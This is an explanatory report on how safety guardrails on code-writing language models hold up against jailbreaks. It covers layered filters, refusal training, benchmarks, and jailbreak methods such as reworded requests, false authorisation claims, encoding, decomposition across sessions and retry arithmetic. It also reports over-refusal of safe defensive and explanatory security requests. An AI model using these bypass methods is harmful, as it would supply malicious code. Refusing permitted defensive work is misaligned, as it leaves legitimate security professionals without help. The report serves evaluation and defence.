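# How Well Safety Guardrails on Code-Generating Language Models Withstand Repeated Jailbreak Attempts

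## Guardrails on models that write code

Large language models are trained on very large collections of text, including a good deal of source code, and can turn a plain English description into a working program. Many also run as coding agents, which plan a task, edit files, run the result and correct it over many steps. Models can use the same ability to write harmful programs such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that someone can demand money for the key. Companies that offer these models therefore add guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether developers train them into the model or place them around it.

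The problem grew more serious in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) but could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by themselves. Two months later, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's core, and had built working exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack.

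### How a request passes through a guarded system

When a programmer asks a coding model to repair a website's login page, the first check is on the account making the request, because providers apply looser rules to customers they have vetted. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos.

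The next guardrail is a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers that run during the conversation and screen both the user's requests and the model's answers. Screening the answers matters because a request that looks innocent can call for harmful code. Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless.

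If the request gets past the classifier, the main model may still decline it, because developers train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trains the model to refuse. Strictly, "refusal" means only that the model itself declines. A classifier's block has a different cause, though the two can look the same to the user. Persuading a model not to refuse has no effect on the classifier that screens its answer, and a company can replace a classifier without retraining the model.

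Some developers reroute risky requests to another model instead of refusing them. OpenAI rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic made a similar arrangement when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the requests that the classifiers caught, with a notice to the user, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and that Anthropic counted about 60% fewer of these blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Rerouting makes a mistaken block less disruptive for an honest programmer, who still gets a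 decent answer. It also complicates testing, since a researcher who receives working code has to check which model wrote it.

The last layer reviews traffic after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests. A check on single messages tends to miss these attacks, because a person can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless (researchers call this decomposition), and the purpose may show only when the parts are viewed together. Later review can also use more powerful classifiers, because no user is waiting. Anthropic was already pairing such offline classifiers with its real-time ones in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers who use its models through the API may temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. A whole organisation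 can lose access if it has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users.

Anthropic calls this stacking of measures "defense in depth" and concedes that none of them is perfect alone. If, for example, three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers probably miss some of the same requests, since a disguise that misleads the input classifier may well mislead the main model too. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same requests, and one in ten still gets through. Only testing the whole system can show where a given product falls between those two figures.

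### The vocabulary of attacks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its guardrails should prevent. For example, if a library runs a chatbot whose only rule is never to reveal how a novel ends, a way of prompting that gets it to reveal an ending is a jailbreak.

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer a specific request it would otherwise refuse, while a universal jailbreak works on nearly all such requests. Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, even when what they unlock is harmful, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do with them. How much a technique must unlock to count as universal varies, even within one company. In May 2025 Anthropic used the term for techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain. At the launch of Fable 5 it defined a universal jailbreak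 as any prompt, script or harness (the software wrapped around a model) that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A technique that extracted such information for 60% of the questions in a domain would meet the first definition and arguably fail the second, so a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak needs to include the definition they used.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack uses prompts written in advance and sends them unchanged whatever the model answers, while an adaptive attack rewords each new prompt based on the previous answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one evaluation for static jailbreaks and another for multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread over several messages of one conversation. A multi-turn attack is still static if all its messages are written in advance and sent unchanged.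 A good result against static attacks is weak evidence that guardrails would stop a determined person, because that person can adapt to the model's answers.

The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that a judge scores as answered. The choice between requests and attempts can change the result greatly. Suppose a tester tries five wordings on each of ten novels, and exactly one wording per novel gets the chatbot to reveal the ending. The success rate is 20% if the tester counts attempts, since ten of the fifty worked, but 100% if the tester counts requests, since the chatbot revealed all ten endings. The judge, who may be a person or another model, also makes errors, such as counting a confident but wrong ending as a success.

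Finally, some information is dual use, which in cybersecurity means useful to both attackers and defenders. In the library example, a complete plot summary is dual use because it helps a teacher prepare a lesson but spoils the book for someone halfway through it. A chatbot that withholds every summary to protect that reader also withholds them from the teacher.

### Declining to write malware and writing code without bugs

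Research on the "code security" of language models examines both whether a model refuses requests for malicious code and whether the ordinary code it writes contains bugs that an attacker could exploit. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen collections of test prompts, Young and Moody (2026) call the first kind of test refusal evaluation and the second vulnerability evaluation, and they complain that the literature routinely conflates the two.

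A tester who asks for a login page that secretly sends visitors' passwords to a stranger is testing whether the model refuses deliberate misuse, and the result is whether it refuses or complies. A tester who asks for a normal login page is testing for accidental vulnerabilities. The model is expected to comply, and the result comes from a security audit of the code, which might find that the page handles passwords insecurely. A model could pass either test and fail the other. How well guardrails hold under pressure is a question only about deliberate misuse, because an honest programmer who receives insecure code has not bypassed a guardrail.

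Within refusal testing, Young and Moody distinguish prompts that ask for an explanation of harmful software from prompts that ask for the software itself. They cite their own unpublished benchmark, in which thirteen coding models refused almost every request for an explanation but refused the matching requests for code less often, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. Outsiders cannot yet check those figures, but if they are roughly right, a single refusal rate covering both kinds of prompt depends heavily on the proportion of each.

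### Why code is hard to police

Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 after a reported jailbreak led to a suspension of nearly three weeks. Anthropic then published its own system for sorting cybersecurity requests into four classes, which it trains the model's classifiers to tell apart. Penetration testing, in the second row below, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does.

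| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; debugging other malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block it until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction as a precaution |
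| Benign use | Debugging ordinary code; managing patches | Allow it; any block is probably a mistake |

Tasks that use the same skill can fall into different classes. Debugging is benign unless the program is malware, in which case it is prohibited. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, since defenders do it every day. Work on vulnerabilities falls into three of the four classes: fixing a simple or already identified flaw is benign, finding one that other models or tools could also find is low-risk, and finding one that other widely available models would miss is high-risk. The boundary between low-risk and high-risk depends as much on the state of the industry as on the request. When a competitor releases a better model, finding some flaws becomes low-risk instead of high-risk, even if the prompt is the same.

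Anthropic weighs benefits against harms even for the activities it prohibits. Its help page from the same summer, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, described these activities as having "little to no legitimate defensive application". But in its longer account for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software. It justifies the ban by arguing that the techniques as a whole help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic therefore knowingly accepts that some security professionals will lose help with lawful work.

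In the high-risk class, the text of a request often doesn't show whether the model should help. A consultant hired by a clinic to test its patient portal and a thief who wants the patient records may both ask, in the same words, for help getting past the same login page, and the same code would work for both. The difference lies in the answer to Anthropic's question, "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The consultant has a contract, but the model has only the conversation, in which a thief can just as easily claim to have one. A guardrail that accepts such claims is easy to fool, but ignoring them means refusing the consultant too.

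Providers have responded by moving the question out of the conversation and into the access tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the models on general release block most cybersecurity work, and introduces three levels of access for people who can show who they are. The conditions appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
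- Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations qualify, with up to 75 users each. A company's in-house testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

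Some requests are prohibited in every tier, including those for extortion or mass destruction of data and any with stated malicious intent. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which requires separate approval for access to its specialist models.

Vetting establishes who is asking much better than a prompt can. It does less to keep that person within the scope of a particular job, since a licensed tester, or an agent working for one, can stray outside the contract, accidentally or deliberately. OpenAI tells its customers that trusted access does not set the scope of an engagement, and that where an agent can take sensitive actions, they should check each proposed step against the approved scope before it runs. OpenAI also trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it introduced for security researchers in November 2026, to stay within the scope that the researchers set, though they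 still have to tell the model what that scope is.

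## How models learn to refuse malicious code, and how often they do

### What counts as a refusal

Many answers from coding models fall between a clear refusal and working malware, so counting refusals requires a rule for the doubtful cases. Under a workable definition, a model refuses a request for malicious code if its answer doesn't attempt the harmful part and contains nothing that would materially help someone finish it. A block by a classifier does not count as a refusal because it is not the model's own answer.

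A model has complied if it explains at length why stealing passwords is wrong but then writes the whole login page that secretly sends visitors' passwords to a stranger. A judge that looks for apologetic phrases would probably score that answer as a refusal.

Whether partial code counts as a refusal depends on which part is missing. A model that writes an ordinary login page but leaves out the theft has refused the harmful part and helped with the rest, while one that writes the theft but leaves the stranger's address blank has complied, because anyone can fill it in. Coding agents are harder to classify because they save files as they work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on finding and exploiting software flaws, and counted a run as refused if the provider's filter cut it off. In twelve of those runs, the agent had already left working attack code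 in its workspace.

A model that tries to write malicious code has complied with the request, even if the code does not run. A weak model that writes broken ransomware does no damage, but its refusal training has still failed, and a more capable model with the same training would produce ransomware that works. Testers who check only whether the code works will wrongly conclude that the weak model has a guardrail.

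The last hard case is the harmless substitute. A model asked for the password-stealing page might instead supply one that handles passwords properly. This is a refusal because it meets both conditions, but if the model doesn't mention the switch, a judge may well see code without an apology and record compliance. An unexplained switch would also leave an honest programmer whose request the model misread with a program that doesn't do what they asked for.

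### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which doesn't teach it to refuse requests. They then train it to refuse, usually with a mixture of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model to make the answers in example conversations more likely. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same request, such as a refusal and a harmful program, and adjust the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

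In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) published a complete recipe, including the data and graders, for training a model both to decline malicious requests and to write code without security bugs. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model. Their team at the University of Illinois won the defenders' prize in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams attacked one another's coding models.

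They call the first stage rule learning. For each training prompt, they gave the model written rules on how to work out the user's intent, what content is allowed, and which bugs that prompt was likely to produce. The standard public catalogue of software weaknesses has 943 entries, too many to list every time, so they included only the relevant ones. The rules required the model to either reject the request or help with whatever part of it was safe. The model then wrote eight answers, each with an analysis followed by a reply. Automatic graders checked the answers. A code analyser looked for security bugs, test cases checked whether ordinary programs worked, and a second language model looked for malicious help.

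Liu and colleagues kept one passing answer per prompt, if there was one, and fine-tuned the model on these answers. During fine-tuning, they replaced the detailed rules with a short reminder, so the model had to learn to recall the rules itself.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it fails any. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

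advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

On prompts that tested secure coding, the all-or-nothing reward let the model earn full marks by writing no code, because an answer without code has no bugs. Liu and colleagues therefore reserved the full reward of 1 for secure code, and gave 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. Suppose the model writes four answers to such a prompt, of which one is secure, one is a refusal and two are insecure. The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, which average 0.45, and the advantages are roughly +1.2, +0.8, −1 and −1. Training pushes the model most strongly towards the secure program, but it also makes refusing more likely.

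The 0.8 reward for refusing is high enough that a model expecting more than a fifth of its attempts to contain bugs would earn more on these prompts by always declining. The rest of the training set offsets this incentive, since it includes about 46,000 ordinary coding problems and 11,000 basic security questions on which a refusal earns nothing. Requests for malicious help made up only about 8,000 of the roughly 143,000 prompts at this stage, or about 6%.

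When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, because none is better than the average. To avoid running short of useful examples, Liu and colleagues set the size of each batch according to how many prompts in the previous one had produced mixed rewards. If only half had, they fetched twice as many prompts. This cut the average training step from 694 seconds to 611. In a preliminary trial, they skipped rule learning and went straight to reinforcement learning. This failed because the untrained model could not produce the kind of safety analysis that reinforcement learning builds on.

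In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) write that a model trained to refuse in prose may not refuse when its output has to be code. They propose training models to respond with harmless code in that situation.

### What PurpCode's training achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the finished model, PurpCode-32B, on malicious requests, both undisguised and in the form of known jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave no malicious help.

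| Type of request | PurpCode-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 99.8 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Publicly shared jailbreak templates | 98.7 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| Templates that obscure key words | 99.6 | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Machine-generated templates | 93.9 | 95.6 | 89.4 |
| Automated search (two methods) | 95.5 and 95.7 | not tested | 91.3 and 63.9 |
| Multi-turn | 87.8 | 70.7 | 60.8 |

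Liu and colleagues write that PurpCode-32B did best against every attack, but their figures put Sonnet 4 slightly ahead on two kinds of template. They could not run the search methods on Sonnet 4 because those methods need internal probabilities that the hosted version does not expose. PurpCode's clearest advantage is on multi-turn attacks, although these were also the attacks it resisted least well, possibly because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn prompts.

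These comparisons are with other companies' models, so they don't show how much the training itself added. A controlled experiment on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters gives a better idea, and the gain in refusing malicious requests was small. Before any of this training, the graders found safe answers in 96.1% of the university teams' attack conversations. That rose to 98.2% after rule learning and slipped to 96.8% after reinforcement learning. On a standard set of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, safe answers fell from 99.1% to 96.2%.

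Liu and colleagues attributed that fall to randomness and saw a slight improvement in the 32-billion-parameter version. But a rise from 9 unsafe answers to 38 is larger than chance differences between prompts would normally produce. Another training run might still give a different result. All the models in the main comparison had a system prompt with general safety rules, which may explain why even models with no documented safety training scored well.

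The large gains were in avoiding accidental bugs. On one test of secure coding, the smaller model's share of secure answers rose from 39.6% to 98.4%.

Safety training here barely hurt performance on ordinary programming. On two standard sets of Python problems, the smaller model's share of correct answers rose from 79.9% to 82.4% on one and fell from 68.5% to 66.4% on the other.

The model became safer without refusing more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues used 750 harmless prompts that sound like requests for an attack, and the share that the smaller model answered rose from 90.1% to 97.9%. PurpCode-32B answered 92.7%, compared with 96.1% for Sonnet 4. They also wrote 589 short, harmless coding prompts containing security terms. PurpCode-32B gave a secure answer to 93.5% of those, compared with 87.6% for the next best models.

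The team also applied two older secure-coding methods to the same 14-billion-parameter model, and each did much worse at either handling cyberattack requests safely or answering harmless ones. SafeCoder's model gave safe answers to 99.5% of the 1,000 cyberattack requests but answered only 26.3% of the 750 harmless ones. ProSec's model answered 94.3% of the harmless prompts, but only 82.5% of its answers to the cyberattack requests were safe. SafeCoder looks better on refusal figures alone, but a model that answers so few harmless requests is of little use to a working programmer.

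### From RMCBench to the models of 2026

Early refusal rates for malicious code were low. In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave 473 prompts to eleven models, including ChatGPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They collected 392 public code repositories that matched searches for malware, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the programs did, and checked the summaries by hand before turning them into prompts. The models refused 28.71% of the requests on average. Llama-2-13B had the highest refusal rate, at 48.84%, and ChatGPT-4 ranked sixth, at 35.73%.

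The models refused 40.36% of the time when a prompt described the malicious program in words, but only 11.52% of the time when it supplied malicious code to complete or translate into another programming language. They refused 7.29% of translation requests and 15.36% of completion requests. Translating a working virus arguably adds less harm than writing one from scratch, but Chen and colleagues expected models to refuse both.

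Word choice affected refusals almost as much. The models refused 60.80% of the written requests that contained a word such as "virus" or "attack", and 28.43% of those that described what the program should do without such words. This suggests that models at the time reacted largely to the words and much less to what the code would do. Another 100 of the 282 written requests included a jailbreak template. Without those 100, the refusal rate for written requests was about 43%.

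By 2026 the results were mixed. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, available only through their providers, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each of 430 programs with known flaws, they made three requests: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that shows it is real, and write an exploit that uses it to do damage. Three security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that needed less work to become a usable attack. Saebo and colleagues counted all explanations, and proofs of concept that scored 1 or 2, as safe. They counted everything else as risky.

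Five of the closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 703 risky requests. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the 587 safe ones. Astra's mistakes were nearly all of one kind: it refused every low-risk proof of concept but only five of the 430 requests for an explanation. Opus 5.5 refused almost half of the explanations as well. Saebo and colleagues combine the two error rates in a single score:

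refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1

A rule that answers every request for an explanation and refuses everything else would score 0.733. The best model, Astra, scored 0.724, so current guardrails do slightly worse than a rule that ignores how dangerous a particular proof of concept is. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that helped with some risky work, refused low-risk proofs of concept more often (93.0%) than high-risk ones (75.8%).

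The three open-weight models refused almost no requests. GLM 5.3 answered all 1,290, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined five, and the ten refusals recorded for MiMo V2.6 Pro all came from a filter at the company hosting it. The models also completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

Very few of the closed models' refusals meet the definition above. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals, of which 5,586 were provider filters or switches to a weaker model and only 28 came from the model itself. The models might have refused more often without the filters, which often acted first. In 863 of Astra's 865 cases, the filter acted immediately. Opus 4.8, however, worked through an average of about 247,000 tokens (chunks of text of roughly a word each) without declining before the filter stopped it.

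A test of the model with looser filters, Mythos 5.1, gives more information about trained refusal. In the test described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models and kept helping with dual-use work. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, though that finding covers all of Anthropic's usage rules, not just code. It also accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

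Refusals have generally become more common with each model generation, but unevenly. In a set of hacking experiments with agents, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) recorded refusals in 6% of runs with GPT-5, 33% with GPT-5.1 and 56% with GPT-5.4. For Claude, the figures were 0% with Opus 4, 14% with Opus 4.5 and 10% with Opus 4.6. Each Claude model had only about 40 runs, so the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is only one or two runs, which is within noise.

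The 2024 and 2026 results are not directly comparable, because RMCBench tested mainly requests for malware, while Saebo and colleagues tested requests for work on vulnerabilities, which professionals do legitimately every day. Still, it seems safe to say that the leading closed products now block far more than the models of 2024 did, that filters do much of the blocking, and that a person who downloads a capable open-weight model meets very little resistance.

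Over-refusal has also become a practical problem for defenders. Saebo and colleagues report that in July 2026, after OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the leading commercial agents refused to help the company with critical defensive work. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

### Why refusal rates do not compare

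The same model can refuse everything in one test and nothing in another. In one test in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. In another, Sonnet 4.5 never refused. When Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did refuse, they cited an American computer-crime law and the fact that the web address belonged to a real site. The paper criticises the models for relying too much on web addresses to decide whether a target is real. If that is right, a tester could change the refusal rate considerably by changing the address.

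Young and Moody found such differences throughout the thirteen prompt collections they reviewed. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Most use single written requests, but others supply existing code, spread the request over a conversation or have the model run the program itself. In AdvBench, a 2023 collection that also covers fraud and weapons, models with safety training refused nearly all the plain requests. In CIRCLE, which asks models to run code that uses up a computer's memory or processor time, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. Using up memory on a machine the provider controls does much less harm than ransomware, so these low rates don't mean that the models would write ransomware.

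A collection's overall refusal rate depends on its mix of prompts. In RMCBench, models refused 40% of the 282 written requests but under 12% of the 191 that supply code, which gives the overall rate of 28.71%. A different mix would have changed that figure even if the models had behaved the same way.

The mix of explanations and programs has the same effect, since the gap between their refusal rates reached 71.8 percentage points in the unpublished benchmark that Young and Moody cite. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to explain how a keylogger works (a program that secretly records what someone types) and 35% of requests to write one. It would refuse 80% of a collection with three explanations for every program, and 50% of a collection with the proportions reversed.

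Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, released a set of 6,675 prompts that lets testers separate requests for malicious programs from requests for harmful knowledge. It includes 4,748 of the first kind and 1,923 of the second. They argue that coding models should refuse more reliably than general chatbots, because a single failure can produce a program that is ready to run. They add that researchers cannot yet tell whether coding models do so.

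A second source of trouble is the judge. Most testers now use a language model to decide whether an answer was a refusal, since nobody wants to read thousands of answers by hand. The usual way to check such labels is to have several judges score the same answers and to calculate Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

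A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is high when most answers get the same label. If two judges each labeled a random 90% of answers as refusals, they would still agree 82% of the time. With those proportions, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections reports such a statistic for its refusal labels. Some rely on the authors' own labels, and others on automatic checks of what the code did when it ran. These substitutes have some value, and an execution log is arguably better evidence than any judge's opinion, but readers can't tell from them how many of the reported refusals another judge would have counted.

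The limited evidence on accuracy suggests that the choice of judge matters. In MalwareBench, one of the thirteen, three experts labelled 300 answers by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them about 80% of the time, compared with about 69% for Llama-3.3-70B. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as their judge for PurpCode, but with their own scoring rules, so the 69% may not apply there. They also replaced the original judge for the 1,000 cyberattack requests because it had been marking general explanations as help with an attack. That change may have been right, but it means their 99% cannot be compared with earlier results on the same prompts.

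Errors by the judge distort the measured refusal rate most when a model refuses nearly everything. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests, and the judge mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of compliant answers. The measured refusal rate is then 86%, and the model appears to comply almost three times as often as it does. For a model that refuses half of all requests, the same judge's errors cancel out and the measured rate is correct. Judge errors can therefore make two models' refusal rates look closer together, or further from perfect, than they are.

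Using several judges helps with some of this. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) used the majority vote of five language models to sort prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash put the fewest prompts in the code group, 1,317, while another judge put 1,853 there. The gap arose partly because Gemini 3 Flash returned 430 errors. Used alone, it would have lost 13.7% of the prompts, but the panel lost none. However, these judges were labelling prompts, and deciding whether an answer is a refusal is likely to be harder.

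Human experts are also an imperfect standard. The three specialists who scored proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues had more than five years' experience on average and detailed written guidelines. Any two of them gave the same score 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

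## Jailbreaks by single prompt and by repeated attempts

When a model refuses to write malicious code, the user can disguise the request or try again. Some tests send each disguised request once, while others continue over many messages. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Four weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit

Researchers have published a great many jailbreak methods, but most of them exploit one or more of four weaknesses.

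The simplest jailbreak uses unfamiliar wording. Refusal training can include only a limited number of example requests. The model learns to refuse similar requests, but it may not refuse one that restates an example in very different words or in a language with few training examples. More varied training examples help until somebody finds wording they don't cover.

Users can also give a model a false context, by claiming a job, contract or other reason that would make the request acceptable if true, or by presenting the request as part of a story. The model may correctly identify what the code would do and still help, because it is wrong about who is asking or why. Extra training examples are of limited use here because honest professionals make the same claims.

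Other jailbreaks disguise the request by changing its format, for example by encoding the text. Models learn to read many formats during their initial training, and refusal training probably covers fewer of them. A disguise works only if the model can read it, so a weak model sometimes fails to help because it doesn't understand the request. A classifier that screens answers has an advantage against these attacks because the attacker usually wants readable code.

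The hardest weakness to fix is probably vulnerability to decomposition, in which a person spreads their intent over several messages. A program that lists a user's files, copies them and sends them to another computer could be a backup tool or spyware, and a model that has seen only the first two parts has no good reason to refuse. It has to track what the parts do together and stop helping at the right moment.

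### What one disguised prompt achieves

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, measured how much disguising a malicious request helps an attacker when each prompt is sent on its own. For their benchmark, MalwareBench, they wrote 320 requests for malicious software by hand, in six groups such as information theft and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working). They then rewrote each request with 11 published jailbreak methods, producing 3,520 prompts. All the methods are black-box, meaning an attacker only needs to be able to send the model text. Li and colleagues sent the prompts to 29 models and had three language models judge the answers.

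They report that the average rejection rate fell from 60.93% for plain requests to 39.92% for disguised ones. Their detailed results suggest a smaller drop. In those results, the 29 models refused 49.65% of the disguised prompts on average. The average for plain requests, 61.12%, covers only 12 of the models, and those 12 refused 53.5% of the disguised prompts. For these 12 models, the disguises lowered refusals by less than 8 percentage points.

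Even that figure depends on which model judges the answers. For the same 12 models, the refusal rate for disguised prompts was 47.3% according to Llama 3.3, 48.8% according to GPT-4o and 64.4% according to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was the least reliable judge. On a sample checked by human experts, it agreed with them on whether an answer was a refusal 74% of the time, compared with 87% for Llama 3.3 and 90% for GPT-4o. Its result would mean that the disguises made the models slightly more likely to refuse. The two better judges imply that the disguises lowered the refusal rate by 12 to 14 points, which is probably the fairest estimate.

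Some disguises increased refusals. OpenAI's o1-preview refused 70% of the plain requests and 77% of the disguised ones, perhaps because an elaborate disguise can look more suspicious than a plain request.

The simplest disguise, replacing incriminating words with neutral ones, worked best, and models refused only 31.9% of those prompts. They refused about half of the prompts that added a fictional setting or a persuasive argument. Refusal rates for methods that hid the text in another format ranged from about 41% to 73%. This fits the RMCBench finding that models reacted largely to wording.

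Refusal rates also varied with the type of malware. Models refused about 71% of disguised prompts for denial-of-service tools and 38% of those for stealing information. Of the plain requests, they refused 66.7% of the detailed ones and 47.5% of the vague ones, possibly because a vague request is easier to read as innocent.

Newer models were not always safer. CodeLlama-70B refused 77% of the disguised prompts, while the later Llama-3.3-70B refused 40%. Li and colleagues suspect that engineers paid less attention to the model's own refusals once they could release it with a separate filter, Llama Guard. They offer no direct evidence for this, but relying on a separate filter would be unfortunate for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

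These averages understate what an attacker could do by trying all 11 methods, since only one has to work. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 refused every prompt made with one method but only 5% of those made with another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 18% to 96%, depending on the method.

### Four ways of trying again

"Repeated attempts" can mean several things, and each calls for a different defence.

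| What the person does | What changes between attempts | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same request again | Only the random element in the model's answer | More consistent refusals; limits on the number of attempts |
| Rewords the request | The wording, claimed context or format | Training on more varied examples; screening the answers |
| Escalates within one conversation | Everything said so far, including any help already given | Judging the whole conversation instead of the latest message |
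| Splits the task across sessions | The part of the task that each session contains | Reviewing an account's activity over days or weeks |

Sending the same request again can work because models' outputs are usually partly random. A model might decline a borderline request nine times and answer it on the tenth. Attackers can also reword the request between attempts, either by hand or with an automated search, and people have used automated searches against classifiers as well as models.

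In an escalating conversation, the user starts with an acceptable request and asks for a little more each time. The model's earlier answers become part of its input, so each new request looks like a small step from one it has already fulfilled. The malicious purpose may become obvious by the end, though, and a model that evaluates the whole conversation has a chance to detect it.

Splitting the task across sessions removes that chance, because no single session contains a malicious request. Better refusal training can't solve this, because the model would have to refuse ordinary programming work. The provider may see the pattern in the account's history, unless the person uses several accounts or several companies' models. Coding agents make the splitting easier, since software can hand out the parts automatically.

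### The arithmetic of retries

A refusal rate for single attempts can make a guardrail look much stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model refuses a request 98% of the time. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. It passes 50% at the 35th attempt and 95% at the 149th. If the model refused 99.9% of the time instead, the chance after 50 attempts would be only about 5%, and reaching 50% would take 693 attempts. This increase of 1.9 percentage points in the refusal rate multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 20.

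Real attempts are not independent, and the 64% can be wrong in either direction.

A 2% success rate is usually an average over many requests, some more likely to succeed than others. If every request has a 2% chance, 50 attempts at each will unlock about 64% of them. If 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, 50 attempts at each will still unlock only 2%. If half have a 4% chance and the rest have none, the result is about 43%. Resending requests unlocks the most when all of them have the same chance, so a calculation that assumes equal chances gives an upper limit for that tactic.

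Repeating a request in the same conversation also resends the earlier refusals, which may make another refusal more likely. Starting a new conversation removes them. Resending a blocked request achieves little against a classifier that screens requests, because it will normally classify identical text the same way every time. Repeated attempts may get different results from a classifier that screens answers, because the model generates a new answer each time.

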